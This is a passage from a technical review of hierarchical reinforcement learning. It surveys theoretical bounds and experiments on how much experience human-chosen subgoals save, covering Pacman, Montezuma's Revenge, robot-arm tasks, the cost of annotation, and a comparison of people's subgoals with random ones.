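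The proof requires one-way subgoals, meaning that the agent can reach each one at most once per episode. Picking up a key qualifies if the agent can't drop it. Without this condition the agent may keep collecting a bonus and never finish, like the bicycle that went round in circles.

Zhai and colleagues saw a similar problem in a small version of Pacman, where the player must eat all the food before a ghost catches it. They trained agents by Q-learning with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing, and varied the extra rewards. The table gives the share of 1,000 test games that each agent won:

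| Extra rewards | After 500 episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per food pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per food pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

The player can eat each pellet only once, but it can collect the survival reward at every step. The agent with the survival reward concentrated on dodging the ghost and was eventually caught. The food rewards saved hundreds of episodes early on, but the agent without them had nearly caught up by episode 1,500, so the final results differed little.

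In a sweep, the program updates every state without first having to find it, so the number of sweeps does not measure how much experience an agent needs. Zhai and colleagues therefore also tested Q-learning agents that had to explore. Their grid had three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors. All agents received 10 for reaching the goal, and half also received 2 for each key and each door. After 40 episodes, 90 of the 100 agents with bonuses reached the goal, compared with 3 of the 100 without. After 160 episodes, all 100 agents with bonuses reached it, compared with 74 without. The theory covers only sweeps in deterministic tasks, but in this experiment the bonuses also helped agents that had to explore.

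If every successful route passes the same subgoals in the same order, the agent still learns the shortest path. If there are several routes, the subgoal bonuses may lead it to take a longer one. In another grid, the shortest route took 12 steps, and a 24-step route passed more keys and doors. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal reward of 10 is worth about 3.1 at the start of the short route and 0.9 at the start of the long one. A few extra bonuses of 2 can outweigh this difference of about 2.3, and agents trained with these rewards settled on the 24-step route. When Zhai and colleagues raised the goal reward to 1,000, the agents eventually took the short route, but this required much more training. After 150 episodes, all 100 agents reached the goal, in an average of 22.5 steps. The average was 19.4 after 750 episodes and 12.2 after 3,150.

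### The least experience a learner could need

Neither calculation gives the number of episodes that an agent needs when it has to explore an unknown environment. In 2023, Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derived a lower bound on this number for hierarchical agents. A lower bound of this kind is an amount of experience that no algorithm can do without on the hardest tasks of a given size. For flat agents, an earlier result puts it at

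$$\frac{S\,A\,H^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and a logarithmic term. Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the maximum length of an episode and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which the agent may fall short of the best policy. For an agent with a high-level policy and a goal-conditioned low-level policy, Robert and colleagues' bound is the larger of two terms:

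$$\max\left(\frac{S_l\,K\,A\,H_l^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{S_h\,K\,H_h^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The left term is for the low-level policy, which distinguishes $S_l$ states, can receive any of $K$ subgoals and has $H_l$ steps to reach each one. The right term is for the high-level policy, which distinguishes $S_h$ states and chooses $H_h$ subgoals per episode.

The five-room example has four movements, four exits per room and episodes of 100 steps divided into five subgoals of 20 steps each. Without the common factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$, the flat bound is 450 × 4 × 100² = 18,000,000. The low-level term is 90 × 4 × 4 × 20² = 576,000, and the high-level term is 5 × 4 × 5² = 500. The hierarchical bound is therefore about 31 times lower. The shorter horizon lowers the bound by a factor of 25 and reuse lowers it by a factor of 5, while learning four exits raises it by a factor of 4. If the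 rooms were all different and the low-level policy had to distinguish all 450 states, the hierarchical bound would be about six times lower than the flat one.

The bound depends only on the larger term, so a decomposition helps most when it spreads the difficulty evenly over the two levels. In the example, nearly all the difficulty is at the low level, so a designer could add many more identical rooms before the bound rose. Extra subgoals raise the bound because they increase both terms. A decomposition can also be useless. Any task becomes formally hierarchical if the high-level policy has the final goal as its only subgoal and the low-level policy sees the full state, but this doesn't make the task easier to learn.

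Robert and colleagues tested a hierarchical form of Q-learning on mazes with between 4 and 1,024 rooms. When the rooms were identical, it had little advantage over ordinary Q-learning in mazes with 4 or 16 rooms, but a large advantage in the biggest mazes. When they used four different room layouts, the hierarchical agent learned more slowly in the small mazes, as expected from the low-level term. They point out that nobody knows whether any algorithm can reach their bound. If the hierarchical bound is lower than the flat one, hierarchy could reduce the experience needed, but an actual hierarchical agent might still need more than a flat one.

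*On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), had earlier found similar conditions. According to Yan and Lipton's summary in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, learning is efficient when the task contains many copies of the same small room and the agent can leave each part through only a few states. The number of exits matters because the high-level policy has to plan for every state in which a subtask might end.

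Drappo, Robert and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, made a stronger comparison. They studied regret, the total reward an agent loses during training because it does not yet follow the best policy. For their own hierarchical algorithm they proved an upper bound, a level that its regret will not exceed (with high probability), and compared it with a lower bound for every flat algorithm. Ignoring constants, they expect the hierarchical algorithm to win when

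$$\text{kinds of room} \times \text{states in the largest room} \times \text{most exits from a room} < \text{states in the whole task}$$

The five-room building with four exits just passes, since 1 × 90 × 4 = 360 is less than 450. Either change alone would make it fail: seven destinations per room would raise the left side to 630, and two kinds of room would raise it to 720.

This result assumes that the only reward is at the final goal, that the agent knows the hierarchy in advance (including which room lies behind each exit), and that the best hierarchical policy is as good as the best flat one. The lower bound for flat algorithms comes from the hardest tasks of a given size, which need not contain repeated rooms, so a flat agent might do better than the bound in a building that has them. It did not do better in Drappo and colleagues' tests on a row of identical rooms. The flat and hierarchical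 algorithms performed about equally with two rooms, but with more than four the flat one never found the goal in the time allowed.

### Learning both levels at once

A high-level policy is hard to train while the low-level policy is still changing. An agent that picks "go to the north door" will mostly fail to get there at first and mostly succeed later, so its early experience is a misleading guide to that choice. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an algorithm that learns a single model of movement inside a room. The algorithm uses this model to compute where each low-level policy would take the agent and how uncertain that prediction is. It stops training once it can guarantee, with a chosen probability, that its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for the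 given hierarchy.

The guarantee depends on two conditions. If a low-level policy is nearly optimal for its subtask, then

- it must end up in nearly the same states as an optimal policy, with nearly the same probabilities;
- it must collect nearly the same amount of the task's real reward along the way.

A designer can easily break these conditions by accident. If the subtask reward is 1 for leaving a room by one door and 0.99 for leaving by another, a policy that always uses the second door is almost optimal but takes the agent to a different place. The agent may also sometimes slip and become unable to reach its subgoal in time. One policy might then keep trying while another wanders off, and both would get the same subtask reward despite ending in different states. The condition on real reward fails if the room contains treasure that the subtask reward ignores, because two policies can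 be equally good at reaching the door while only one picks up the treasure.

Jonsson and colleagues write that in every example they know of that meets the conditions, the best policy for each subtask always ends in one particular state. DoorKey's "hold the key" subtask probably wouldn't, because the agent can pick up the key from several squares. Unless the subtask reward distinguishes between these squares, policies that use different ones are equally good but leave the agent in different states. A designer could fix this by specifying which square the agent should pick up the key from.

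When the conditions hold and rewards are sparse, Jonsson and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{S_l\,A\,H_h^2\,H_l^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out logarithmic terms and assuming that the required certainty is high. The bound for the corresponding flat algorithm is larger by a factor of $S_h$, the number of high-level states. In the five-room building this is a factor of five. Rewards that are not sparse make the comparison much less favourable. The hierarchical bound is then lower only if $S_h$ is greater than $H_l^2$, so with 20 steps per subgoal the building would need more than 400 rooms.

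The number of subgoals $K$ does not appear in these bounds, which seems to contradict Robert and colleagues' lower bound. Jonsson and colleagues attribute the difference to the model. All of their subtasks share the same rules of movement, so experience on the way to one door also teaches the agent about the way to another. They also believe that Robert and colleagues' high-level term applies only to agents that must try high-level choices to learn where they lead, whereas their own algorithm can compute this. The robot that worked out seven routes from one model had the same advantage over an agent that has to learn each route afresh.

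Jonsson and colleagues compare two upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that the hierarchical algorithm is faster. If one algorithm needs at most 1,000 episodes and another at most 5,000, the second may still need fewer. A better proof could also lower the flat algorithm's bound. The two algorithms also have different targets, since the best policy the hierarchy allows may be worse than the best flat policy.

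The experiments provide more direct evidence, although with only three random seeds. Jonsson and colleagues tested buildings of 4 to 324 rooms, each made of 3×3 squares. The hierarchical algorithm's training time grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms, while the flat algorithm became too slow to run at 121 rooms. In the smallest buildings, the hierarchical algorithm's guarantee was a poor guide to how quickly it learned, because it took longer than the flat algorithm to satisfy its stopping rule even though it had settled on a good policy sooner.

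Jonsson and colleagues note that Wen and colleagues' earlier guarantee holds on average over a prior distribution of possible tasks, and that the algorithm behind it does not learn a hierarchical policy. They believe their own result is the first explicit bound on the number of episodes needed to learn both levels in parallel.

### When a hierarchy needs more experience

A high-level policy makes fewer decisions than a flat one, but it may have far more options at each decision. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give a rough estimate of this trade-off for an agent that must be able to reach any of $G$ final goals. The experience needed by a flat agent, and by a high-level policy that acts every $n$ steps, is proportional to

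$$\frac{S\,G\,A}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{S\,G\,K}{(1-\gamma^n)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, a flat agent chooses among four actions at every step, and a high-level policy chooses among four subgoals every ten steps. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ for the flat agent is 1,000,000, while $1/(1-\gamma^{10})^3$ for the high-level policy is about 1,140, so the high-level policy would need roughly 870 times less experience. The low-level policy also needs experience, but this addition is usually small in long tasks.

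Now suppose the designer chooses the interval badly and the agent needs a separate subgoal for every possible sequence of ten actions. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, such sequences, and the high-level policy alone would need around 300 times as much experience as the flat agent. Wibault and colleagues offer this argument as intuition and do not prove it, but it explains why a person's short list of subgoals can be valuable. Someone who names three subgoals for DoorKey keeps $K$ at three, however many steps lie between them, but may leave out a subgoal the agent needs.

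Most of their paper is about offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. Here hierarchy could help in a different way, by letting the agent combine examples from similar situations. "Go to the corner straight ahead" occurs all over a maze, while "go to corner A" occurs in one place. Wibault and colleagues call this abstraction, and it is another form of reuse. They compared a flat agent with three hierarchical agents that lacked it and two that had it. All the subgoals came from the recordings rather than from a person. The table shows average success rates over four training runs:

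| Task | Flat agent | Hierarchy without abstraction | Hierarchy with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, simulated ant | 0% | 38–48% | 42–48% |
| Manipulation with two cubes | 50% | 0–3% | 53–67% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 100% | 0–27% | 44–86% |

Hierarchy was enough to make progress in the maze, where the goal is far away. On the two manipulation tasks, the ordinary hierarchical agents did far worse than the flat one. Abstraction made up most of the difference, but the flat agent still did better on the puzzle.

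### The cost of a person's feedback

So far the environment has supplied the reward automatically. In some tasks a person has to supply it by judging what the agent did, so learning also takes up that person's time. Yan and Lipton consider a person who can reliably judge only short stretches of behaviour. In their example of an essay-writing system, rating one argument is easier than rating the whole essay. A high-level policy chooses the arguments, and low-level policies write them out.

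If the person gives each short stretch a numerical score, these scores are provably enough to train both levels, so the person never has to judge a whole episode. Simple comparisons, in which the person only picks the better of two stretches, may not be enough. In a puzzle with a yellow and a green key, comparisons could show which of two attempts to fetch the same key was better without showing which key the agent should fetch. The person may therefore also have to compare high-level plans.

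A person can judge a plan by imagining that the agent will carry out every subgoal perfectly, or by taking account of how well it carries them out at present. Imagining perfect execution is less work, but it biases the judgement while the low-level policies are still poor. In Yan and Lipton's analysis, halving the part of the error that depends on low-level comparisons takes about 16 times as many comparisons if the person imagines perfect execution, but 4 times as many if the person keeps track of the agent's current skill. These results are purely theoretical and assume that the agent can learn to reach every subgoal with certainty. They also measure error against the best policy that pursues the person's subgoals, so the error does not reflect a poor choice of subgoals.

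## How much experience do human subgoals save in experiments?

The saving depends heavily on which agent is used for comparison. Comparing with a flat agent that gets no help measures everything the person contributed, including facts about the task that a flat agent could also have used. Comparing with a flat agent that gets the same facts in another form, such as extra reward, measures what the hierarchy itself adds. Some studies make neither comparison and test only against other hierarchical agents.

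### Continuous control with an expert's abstraction

Jewett and Saisubramanian tested their method on five continuous versions of Minigrid tasks. The agent gets a reward only for finishing, usually after hundreds of steps:

- **U-Maze:** go round a wall to reach the goal.
- **SimpleCrossing:** cross a grid whose walls change between episodes.
- **LavaCrossing:** cross a similar grid with lava in place of the walls.
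- **DoorKey:** the continuous version described earlier.
- **ObjectDelivery:** carry one of three coloured balls or boxes to the goal. There are 107,520 possible arrangements of the objects.

The human input was the "grid" and "room" abstractions described earlier, which the researchers wrote themselves. The grid abstraction fits these tasks unusually well because the researchers made the continuous world by extending Minigrid, and the abstraction is essentially the original Minigrid. An expert describing a real warehouse could not expect such a close match.

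All four comparison methods also use some expert knowledge. One is a flat agent that gets the same shaped reward but no subgoals. LTL2Action follows subgoals from the same planner, but its designers did not address sparse rewards. AAVI is the option-based method mentioned earlier, and HIGL builds its own map of landmarks as it explores. The researchers trained each method five times.

With the grid abstraction, the full method had the highest success rate and needed the fewest samples on all four tasks with learning curves (all but SimpleCrossing). HIGL failed on these tasks, apparently because its map stays fixed when the maze changes. AAVI ran only on U-Maze, where it often got stuck on corners when switching from one option to the next.

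The room abstraction worked well on DoorKey but poorly on U-Maze and LavaCrossing. Those two tasks have only one room, so the agent may cross most of the arena without changing its abstract state. The shaped reward is then nearly as sparse as the original.

An abstraction can also merge states that it should keep apart, a problem called aliasing. The researchers fixed one case by hand, the door cell described earlier, but left smaller mismatches. For instance, an object the agent is dragging can cross into the next cell before the agent does, and the policy has to learn to handle this.

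Comparing the full method with the flat agent with shaping shows how much the subgoals themselves contribute. The flat agent matched the full method on U-Maze and came close on DoorKey, so most of the benefit on those two tasks came from the shaping reward. It did worse on more varied tasks. As DoorKey grew from 6×6 to 12×12 cells, the flat agent got worse quickly, while the full method stayed near perfect up to 10×10 and then declined slightly. On LavaCrossing, shaping helped the flat agent somewhat, but without subgoals it could not adapt to lava in new places.

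Jewett and Saisubramanian also tested agents on tasks they had not trained on. In SimpleCrossing, agents trained on mazes with at most one wall to cross succeeded over 90% of the time on mazes with two or three. In ObjectDelivery, agents that had seen only red and blue objects delivered green and yellow ones 60% of the time. Much of this success comes from the planner, which receives a correct description of each new task. The planner turns "the green ball" into a grid position, and the policy has already learned to move to a position. Agents failed on the new colours when they used the room abstraction, which names the object without giving its position. Adding the object's position to the subgoal improved performance significantly.

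Every agent in these experiments had expert knowledge. The results therefore show which ways of using an abstraction work better, but not how much experience the abstraction saves compared with ordinary flat learning. The paper presents the differences as learning curves and doesn't quantify the saving.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Two studies from 2018 tested human subgoals on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, which Kulkarni and colleagues had used for h-DQN. In the first study, *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), an expert reviews each failed training episode and marks the correct subgoal at every point where the agent had to choose one. The high-level policy learns to imitate these choices, and the low-level policies learn by Q-learning. If the agent chose a wrong subgoal, the program discards its low-level experience from that point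 on, so the agent does not learn from situations it should never have been in.

Le and colleagues divided the room into four subgoals: reach the bottom of the right-hand stairs, get the key, go back to the stairs and open the door. They trained the agent 100 times, with a combined limit of 4 million frames for the low-level policies. They report that the agent learned the first two subgoals in 89 runs and the first three in 81. In almost half of the runs it did not learn the last one, which takes the most steps.

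Their baseline was h-DQN, which had the same tests for reaching subgoals but had to learn on its own which subgoal to pursue. Even when the researchers gave it only the first two subgoals, it failed to master getting the key in every run. They did not test a flat agent on this game.

The researchers did test a flat agent on a second task, a set of 16-room mazes with lava, and it failed. The subgoals there were the rooms to the north, south, east and west, plus the final target. h-DQN never earned any reward in these mazes. When the researchers let h-DQN start halfway along the best route, its success rate levelled off at 30%, and the agent with expert labels soon overtook it without a head start.

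In the second study, *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the expert wrote down rules before training. The rules cover six locations in the room and yield 13 subtasks, such as going from the lower left ladder to the key. A planner arranges subtasks into a sequence and drops those that the agent cannot learn reliably or that do not improve the plan. The researchers also supplied software that finds the player, the skull, the ladders and the platforms on the screen.

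Over 10 runs, the agent first collected the key after about 0.5 million samples and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. Its final plan used seven of the 13 subtasks. h-DQN still did not reliably reach 400 points after about 2.5 million samples. However, h-DQN had no rules about which subtask could follow which, and Lyu and colleagues believe that their subtasks were also easier to learn. The comparison therefore combines the effects of better subtasks and more knowledge. Again, the researchers ran no flat agent on this game.

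They also found that specifying too much can keep an agent from switching to a better plan. In a taxi puzzle with a coupon to collect, they lowered the reward for dropping off the passenger step by step until the best plan was to take the coupon and ignore the passenger. An earlier planning agent, whose fixed goal was to drop off the passenger, learned faster at first than the agent that planned for reward. But it never changed its plan, while the agent that planned for reward later switched to the better one.

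Part of the advantage in both studies may come from how the researchers implemented h-DQN, since Kulkarni and colleagues' own version reached about 400 points. Le and colleagues made the task harder by ending each episode when the player lost a life, and they had to modify h-DQN before it earned any reward. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, still found no public implementation, so they built their own. It was so unstable that they reported the best score it reached during training.

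### Flat agents with the same knowledge

Leung and colleagues tested hierarchy more directly by giving a flat agent the same subgoals. Their flat baseline, QRM, uses a reward machine, a small program that tracks which subgoals the agent has reached and, in most cases, gives a reward of 1 for each. They also tested DAQN, a hierarchical agent whose high-level policy receives only a simplified description of the state. They trained each agent five times in three environments.

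In the puzzle with two keys and two doors, the hierarchical agents trained for 50,000 episodes of up to 300 steps. The flat agent learned much more slowly and needed more episodes, but it eventually earned a higher reward than DAQN. DAQN's high-level policy could not choose the faster route because its simplified description didn't include which key was closer.

The flat agent learned faster in a 3D building where it had only three movement actions to explore and had to visit a blue and a yellow marker before the goal. In the third environment, a set of 30 simulated kitchens, the agent had to close the fridge and then turn off the light. Because this order was fixed, the high-level policy had nothing to learn, and DAQN did about as well as Leung and colleagues' own method.

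The comparison with the flat agent is still flawed, because only the hierarchical agents could relabel failed attempts as successful ones. Leung and colleagues say this is why the flat agent learned the two-key puzzle slowly. Relabelling needs a policy that takes a goal as input, but a flat agent can have such a policy too, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of relabelling.

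In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) collected subgoals that people wrote in their own words. They paired people in a 3D world where a player has to open a gate by placing an object of the right colour on a sensor, and then take an apple. One person typed instructions in a chat window, and the other carried them out. A low-level policy learned to imitate the second person across a wide range of tasks. The researchers then froze this policy and trained a high-level policy to write a new instruction every eight steps, partly by imitating the first person and partly from reward.

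Ahuja and colleagues tested the hierarchical agent on two easy tasks and two hard ones. In the hard tasks, the agent has to look around before it can tell which of several objects it needs. The flat agent had the same data and a similar network. It learned from the recorded actions and also practised predicting the typed instructions. It learned the easy tasks more slowly than the hierarchical agent and failed the hard ones. This is good evidence that the hierarchy itself helped, because the flat agent had the same human knowledge. But the subgoals weren't enough on their own. When the high-level policy learned only from the instructions or only from reward, it failed all four tasks within the training time. The paper doesn't state how many training runs were made.

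### Robot arms and later games

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, report one of the largest recent effects. They trained simulated robot arms on four tasks with two or three stages each, such as opening a box and putting two shoes in it. One agent had a single policy and a detailed hand-written reward for the whole task. For another, the researchers divided the task by hand, wrote a reward for each subtask and trained a separate policy for each. Both kinds of reward used exact information from the simulator. A third agent used subtasks that a program had found in 25 recorded demonstrations. The table gives average success rates over five runs:

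| Task | Single policy, first stage only | Single policy, whole task | Subtasks chosen by hand, whole task | Subtasks found by a program, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 100% | 0% | 62.5% | 95.0% |
| Put shoes in a box | 96.2% | 0% | 68.7% | 81.5% |
| Take shoes out of a box | 92.0% | 0% | 41.2% | 56.2% |
| Empty a container | 20.0% | 0% | 23.8% | 64.8% |
| Average | | 0% | 49.0% | 74.4% |

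The single policy usually learned to open the drawer or box but never completed the second stage. But the agents with subtasks had other advantages. A motion planner moved the arm into position between subtasks, and each policy practised from states close to where the previous one should have stopped. The researchers also gave all policies the same training budget. If this budget applied to each policy separately, an agent with three policies had three times the experience of the agent with one. Results for the hand-chosen subtasks varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 40 percentage points on three of the four tasks.

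The program's better results seem to be due more to its rewards than to any flaw in how people divided the tasks. In the examples that Protopapa and colleagues show, the program's boundaries largely agree with those marked in the simulator. For the shoes-in-box task, they kept the program's subtasks but replaced its learned bonus for finishing each one with the simulator's bonus, and success fell from 81.5% to 58.0%. That is below the result for hand-chosen subtasks, but with five runs and so much variation, the gap between the two could easily be chance.

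Ye and colleagues used human knowledge only at the start of training. They wrote logical rules that choose among ready-made options, such as "climb up", and used these rules to guide a neural network, which then continued to learn without them. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the network averaged 131,842 points, compared with 14,592 for PPO, a standard flat algorithm. PPO earned its points by fighting enemies in a corner and never climbed to the second floor. In Donkey Kong, the network reached 216,793 points, compared with 4,536 for PPO.

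Ye and colleagues tested whether the extra information alone was enough by giving a flat agent the positions of objects as well as the screen image. It scored 4,268 in Donkey Kong, no better than ordinary PPO, so the benefit came from the guidance about what to do. But in Seaquest, the agent averaged 1,802 points after the guided phase alone, compared with 3,247 for PPO from scratch, which they suggest may be due to poor rules or options. These are final scores and do not measure sample efficiency. The researchers also trained the options separately, using experience that the flat agent did not have.

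### From human subgoals to generated ones

Much recent work keeps these designs but automates the person's role. *SCALAR* (2026) uses planning rules much like those of Lyu and colleagues, which specify the conditions that must hold before a skill starts and the effects that follow it, but a language model guides the planning. *LEACL* (2026) uses a language model to divide robot tasks into subtasks and write each one in a formal planning language. In *Beyond Flat Policies* (2026), a planner uses the task description and the camera image to produce the kind of instructions that a person typed in Ahuja and colleagues' study. The robot's policy then learns from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

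The rules can also come from the agent's own experience. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026) had agents learn logical rules on easy versions of DoorKey and two other tasks, then use them on harder versions. These agents learned faster than both PPO and an agent with a reward machine, and reached a higher final reward.

Subgoals generated by a language model may be nearly as useful as human ones when the task is simple. *SCOPE* (2025) compares the two in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items. Hand-written subgoals raised the success rate by only 2%, although the generated ones were much harder to interpret.

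However, replacing the person can increase the experience needed. For DoorKey, *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to propose several lists of subgoals, trains an agent on each and keeps the list with the highest average return. An example list is "pick up the key", "open the door" and "reach the goal", which a person could have written in a few seconds. A comparison with a method that starts from a person's list should include the experience used to train the discarded agents.

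### Sizes of effect and the person's labour

The main comparisons differ in what the flat agent knew and in whether anyone counted the human work:

| Study | Flat agent in the comparison | Main result | Was the person's labour counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewett and Saisubramanian | Same abstraction, used for shaping | Subgoals helped mainly on larger and more varied tasks | No |
| Le and colleagues, Montezuma's Revenge | None | Three subgoals learned in 81 of 100 runs; h-DQN never mastered the second | Partly, as a number of labels |
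| Lyu and colleagues, Montezuma's Revenge | None | 400 points at 1.5 million samples; h-DQN unreliable at 2.5 million | No |
| Leung and colleagues | Same subgoals, used as rewards | Flat agent much slower on the two-key puzzle | No |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Same recordings and instructions | Flat agent failed both hard tasks | No |
| Protopapa and colleagues | Hand-written reward for the whole task | 49.0% success against 0% | No |

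These results can't be combined into one figure. Judging by Lyu and colleagues' numbers, their agent needed at most about 60% of the experience that h-DQN needed, but h-DQN is also a hierarchical agent. When the flat agent never succeeds, as in the experiments by Ahuja and colleagues and by Protopapa and colleagues, the size of the saving is unknown and could be twofold or a thousandfold. For comparison, *HiPER* (2026) reports results for a language-model agent that learns its own subgoals in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. It passed 80% success after about 50 training steps, while flat agents needed about 140, or 2.8 times as many, so it achieved this saving without any subgoals from a person.

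Le and colleagues did the most to include the expert's effort. They count 1 unit for checking whether the agent succeeded and 1 unit for each decision the expert labels. Suppose a task has ten subgoals of ten steps each, and the agent fails at one of them. Labelling every action in the episode takes 100 units. With a hierarchy, the expert labels the ten subgoals, checks ten results and labels the ten actions in the failed subtask, which takes 30 units.

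No person did this work in their experiments, however. In the mazes, a program computed the correct answers. In Montezuma's Revenge, the correct order of subgoals never changed, so the researchers only had to write it once, with a simple detector for each subgoal, and a program then produced the labels. Six of the 100 runs needed more than 20,000 labels, which would have been a lot of work for a human expert.

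Robotics researchers have begun to measure how long people spend on annotation. For *SARM* (2025), people watched videos of a robot folding T-shirts and marked the first and last frame of each subtask. In *Grana* (2026), 12 people annotated 100 recordings of robots. Marking subtasks took them 1.1 minutes per minute of video, while scoring the robot's progress directly with numbers took 2.6 minutes. Reviewers accepted 96% of the subtask annotations and 76% of the numerical scores.

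Even at that rate, labeling the largest collections by hand is impractical. *PDRVLA* (2026) uses subtask labels for 20,101 hours of robot recordings. Marking these by hand would take about 22,000 hours, or roughly 11 years of full-time work for one person. The researchers reused existing labels where they could and had an AI model produce the rest.

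## Does it matter which subgoals the person chooses?

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the subgoals themselves and knew their tasks well. Okudo and Yamada instead collected subgoals from ordinary people and compared them with random ones. If an agent learned equally fast with random subgoals, the person's choice would add nothing, even if having subgoals helped.

### People's subgoals against random ones

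The ten people who marked subgoals for the four rooms and the pinball-like game were aged 23 to 60, and half of them were computer science students. In the four rooms, about a third of the agent's moves are replaced by random ones. For the robot arm, the subgoals were the two steps that all five of the other participants described. All the agents were flat rather than hierarchical, and the subgoals affected their learning only through the counting potential.

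Okudo and Yamada trained three other agents for comparison. One had random subgoals and one had none. The third had the people's subgoals but a "naive" potential, which is high in the subgoal state and zero everywhere else. The table shows how much training each agent needed on average, in episodes for the navigation tasks and in epochs for the robot arm:

| Task and standard | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No subgoals | People's subgoals, naive potential |
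|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, goal within 100 steps | 18.8 | 18.7 | 27.7 | 175 |
| Four rooms, goal within 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball, target within 3,000 steps | 15.0 | 23.8 | 51.7 | 39.8 |
| Pinball, target within 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Pinball, target within 500 steps | 140 | 141 | 163 | 158 |
| Robot arm, 40% success | 42.7 | 87.0 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
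| Robot arm, 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |
| Robot arm, 80% success | 156 | 185 | 187 | 200 |

According to the paper's abstract, shaping with people's subgoals "outperformed all other methods in learning efficiency". The averages nearly bear this out, since people's subgoals were fastest on 11 of the 12 standards that Okudo and Yamada tested. The significance tests support much less:

- In the four rooms, there was no significant difference between people's subgoals, random subgoals and none.
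- In pinball, people's subgoals and random ones both beat having none on three of the four standards, but neither beat the other.
- With the robot arm, people's subgoals beat random ones only at 60% success. They never significantly beat having no subgoals.

In the four rooms, the tests may have missed real differences because they included the naive method, whose results varied much more than the others' (a standard deviation of 444 episodes, against 12 to 18). They showed no significant difference in final performance even between agents that took 19 steps to reach the goal and naive ones that took 552, which is hard to believe. Agents with people's subgoals reached the 50-step standard 18 episodes sooner than those with none. Given 1,000 runs with people's subgoals and 100 without, that gap is about ten times its standard error if every run counts as independent, so it is unlikely to be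 due to chance. Subgoals therefore probably did help in the four rooms, but people's subgoals beat random ones by less than two episodes, which is too little to matter in practice.

Okudo and Yamada's explanation is that random subgoals can be good by luck. They estimate that about 65% of the random subgoals lay on a best path in the four rooms, about 20% in pinball and none in the robot arm task. This explanation fits the results for the four rooms and the robot arm, but it fits pinball less well. Random subgoals in pinball worked nearly as well as people's subgoals and clearly better than no subgoals, even though most of them were off the best path.

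The robot result may have a simpler cause, which is that the agent would hardly ever have reached a random subgoal. Each one was a set of readings for the arm and the box that the agent had to match to within 0.01, and the counting potential adds no reward for a subgoal that the agent never reaches. The agent with random subgoals was therefore probably learning from almost the same reward as the agent with none. If so, the difference between those two agents, 175 epochs against 110, is mostly chance, and the significant gap between people's subgoals and random ones looks larger than it should.

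The way the algorithm used the subgoals mattered far more than who chose them. In the four rooms, learning with the naive potential was about seven times slower than with no subgoals, even though it used the same people's subgoals. The size of the bonus also mattered, and one 100 times too large made the four-room agent worse. Okudo and Yamada chose the size by trying several values with one participant's subgoals. In both navigation tasks, the best value was one-hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. The table doesn't include the training used for this search.

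The paper reports only averages over all participants, so it doesn't show whether some people chose better subgoals than others. The participants also tended to choose similar subgoals. Most of those in the four rooms lay along the same route, and those in pinball clustered around four points where the path branches. People might disagree more, and their choices might matter more, in a task whose structure is harder to see.

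### Do subgoals mainly help the agent explore?

Random subgoals may help because an agent that heads for a distant target explores more of its environment than one that picks a new random action at every step. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) found that better exploration explained most of the advantage of hierarchy on the tasks it tested.

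The experiments used four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, such as walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor or pushing a block to a target. In the best hierarchical agent, every ten steps the high-level policy chose a position relative to the robot, and the low-level policy tried to walk there. Hierarchical agents did well within 10 million steps, while flat agents made almost no progress.

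Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one to separate exploration from learning. The shadow agent took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. If subgoals made the policy easier to learn, the shadow agent should have fallen behind even with good data. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided that each update used the rewards from several steps (three worked best). A flat agent that used multi-step updates but had none of the hierarchical agent's experience made no progress.

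The researchers then gave flat agents similar ways to explore. One method trains one policy to collect reward and a second to walk to random positions, and switches between them every few steps. The other trains five policies to collect reward and every few steps picks one of them at random to act. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. The method with random positions did worse when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and the method with five policies when it had to push a block out of its way.

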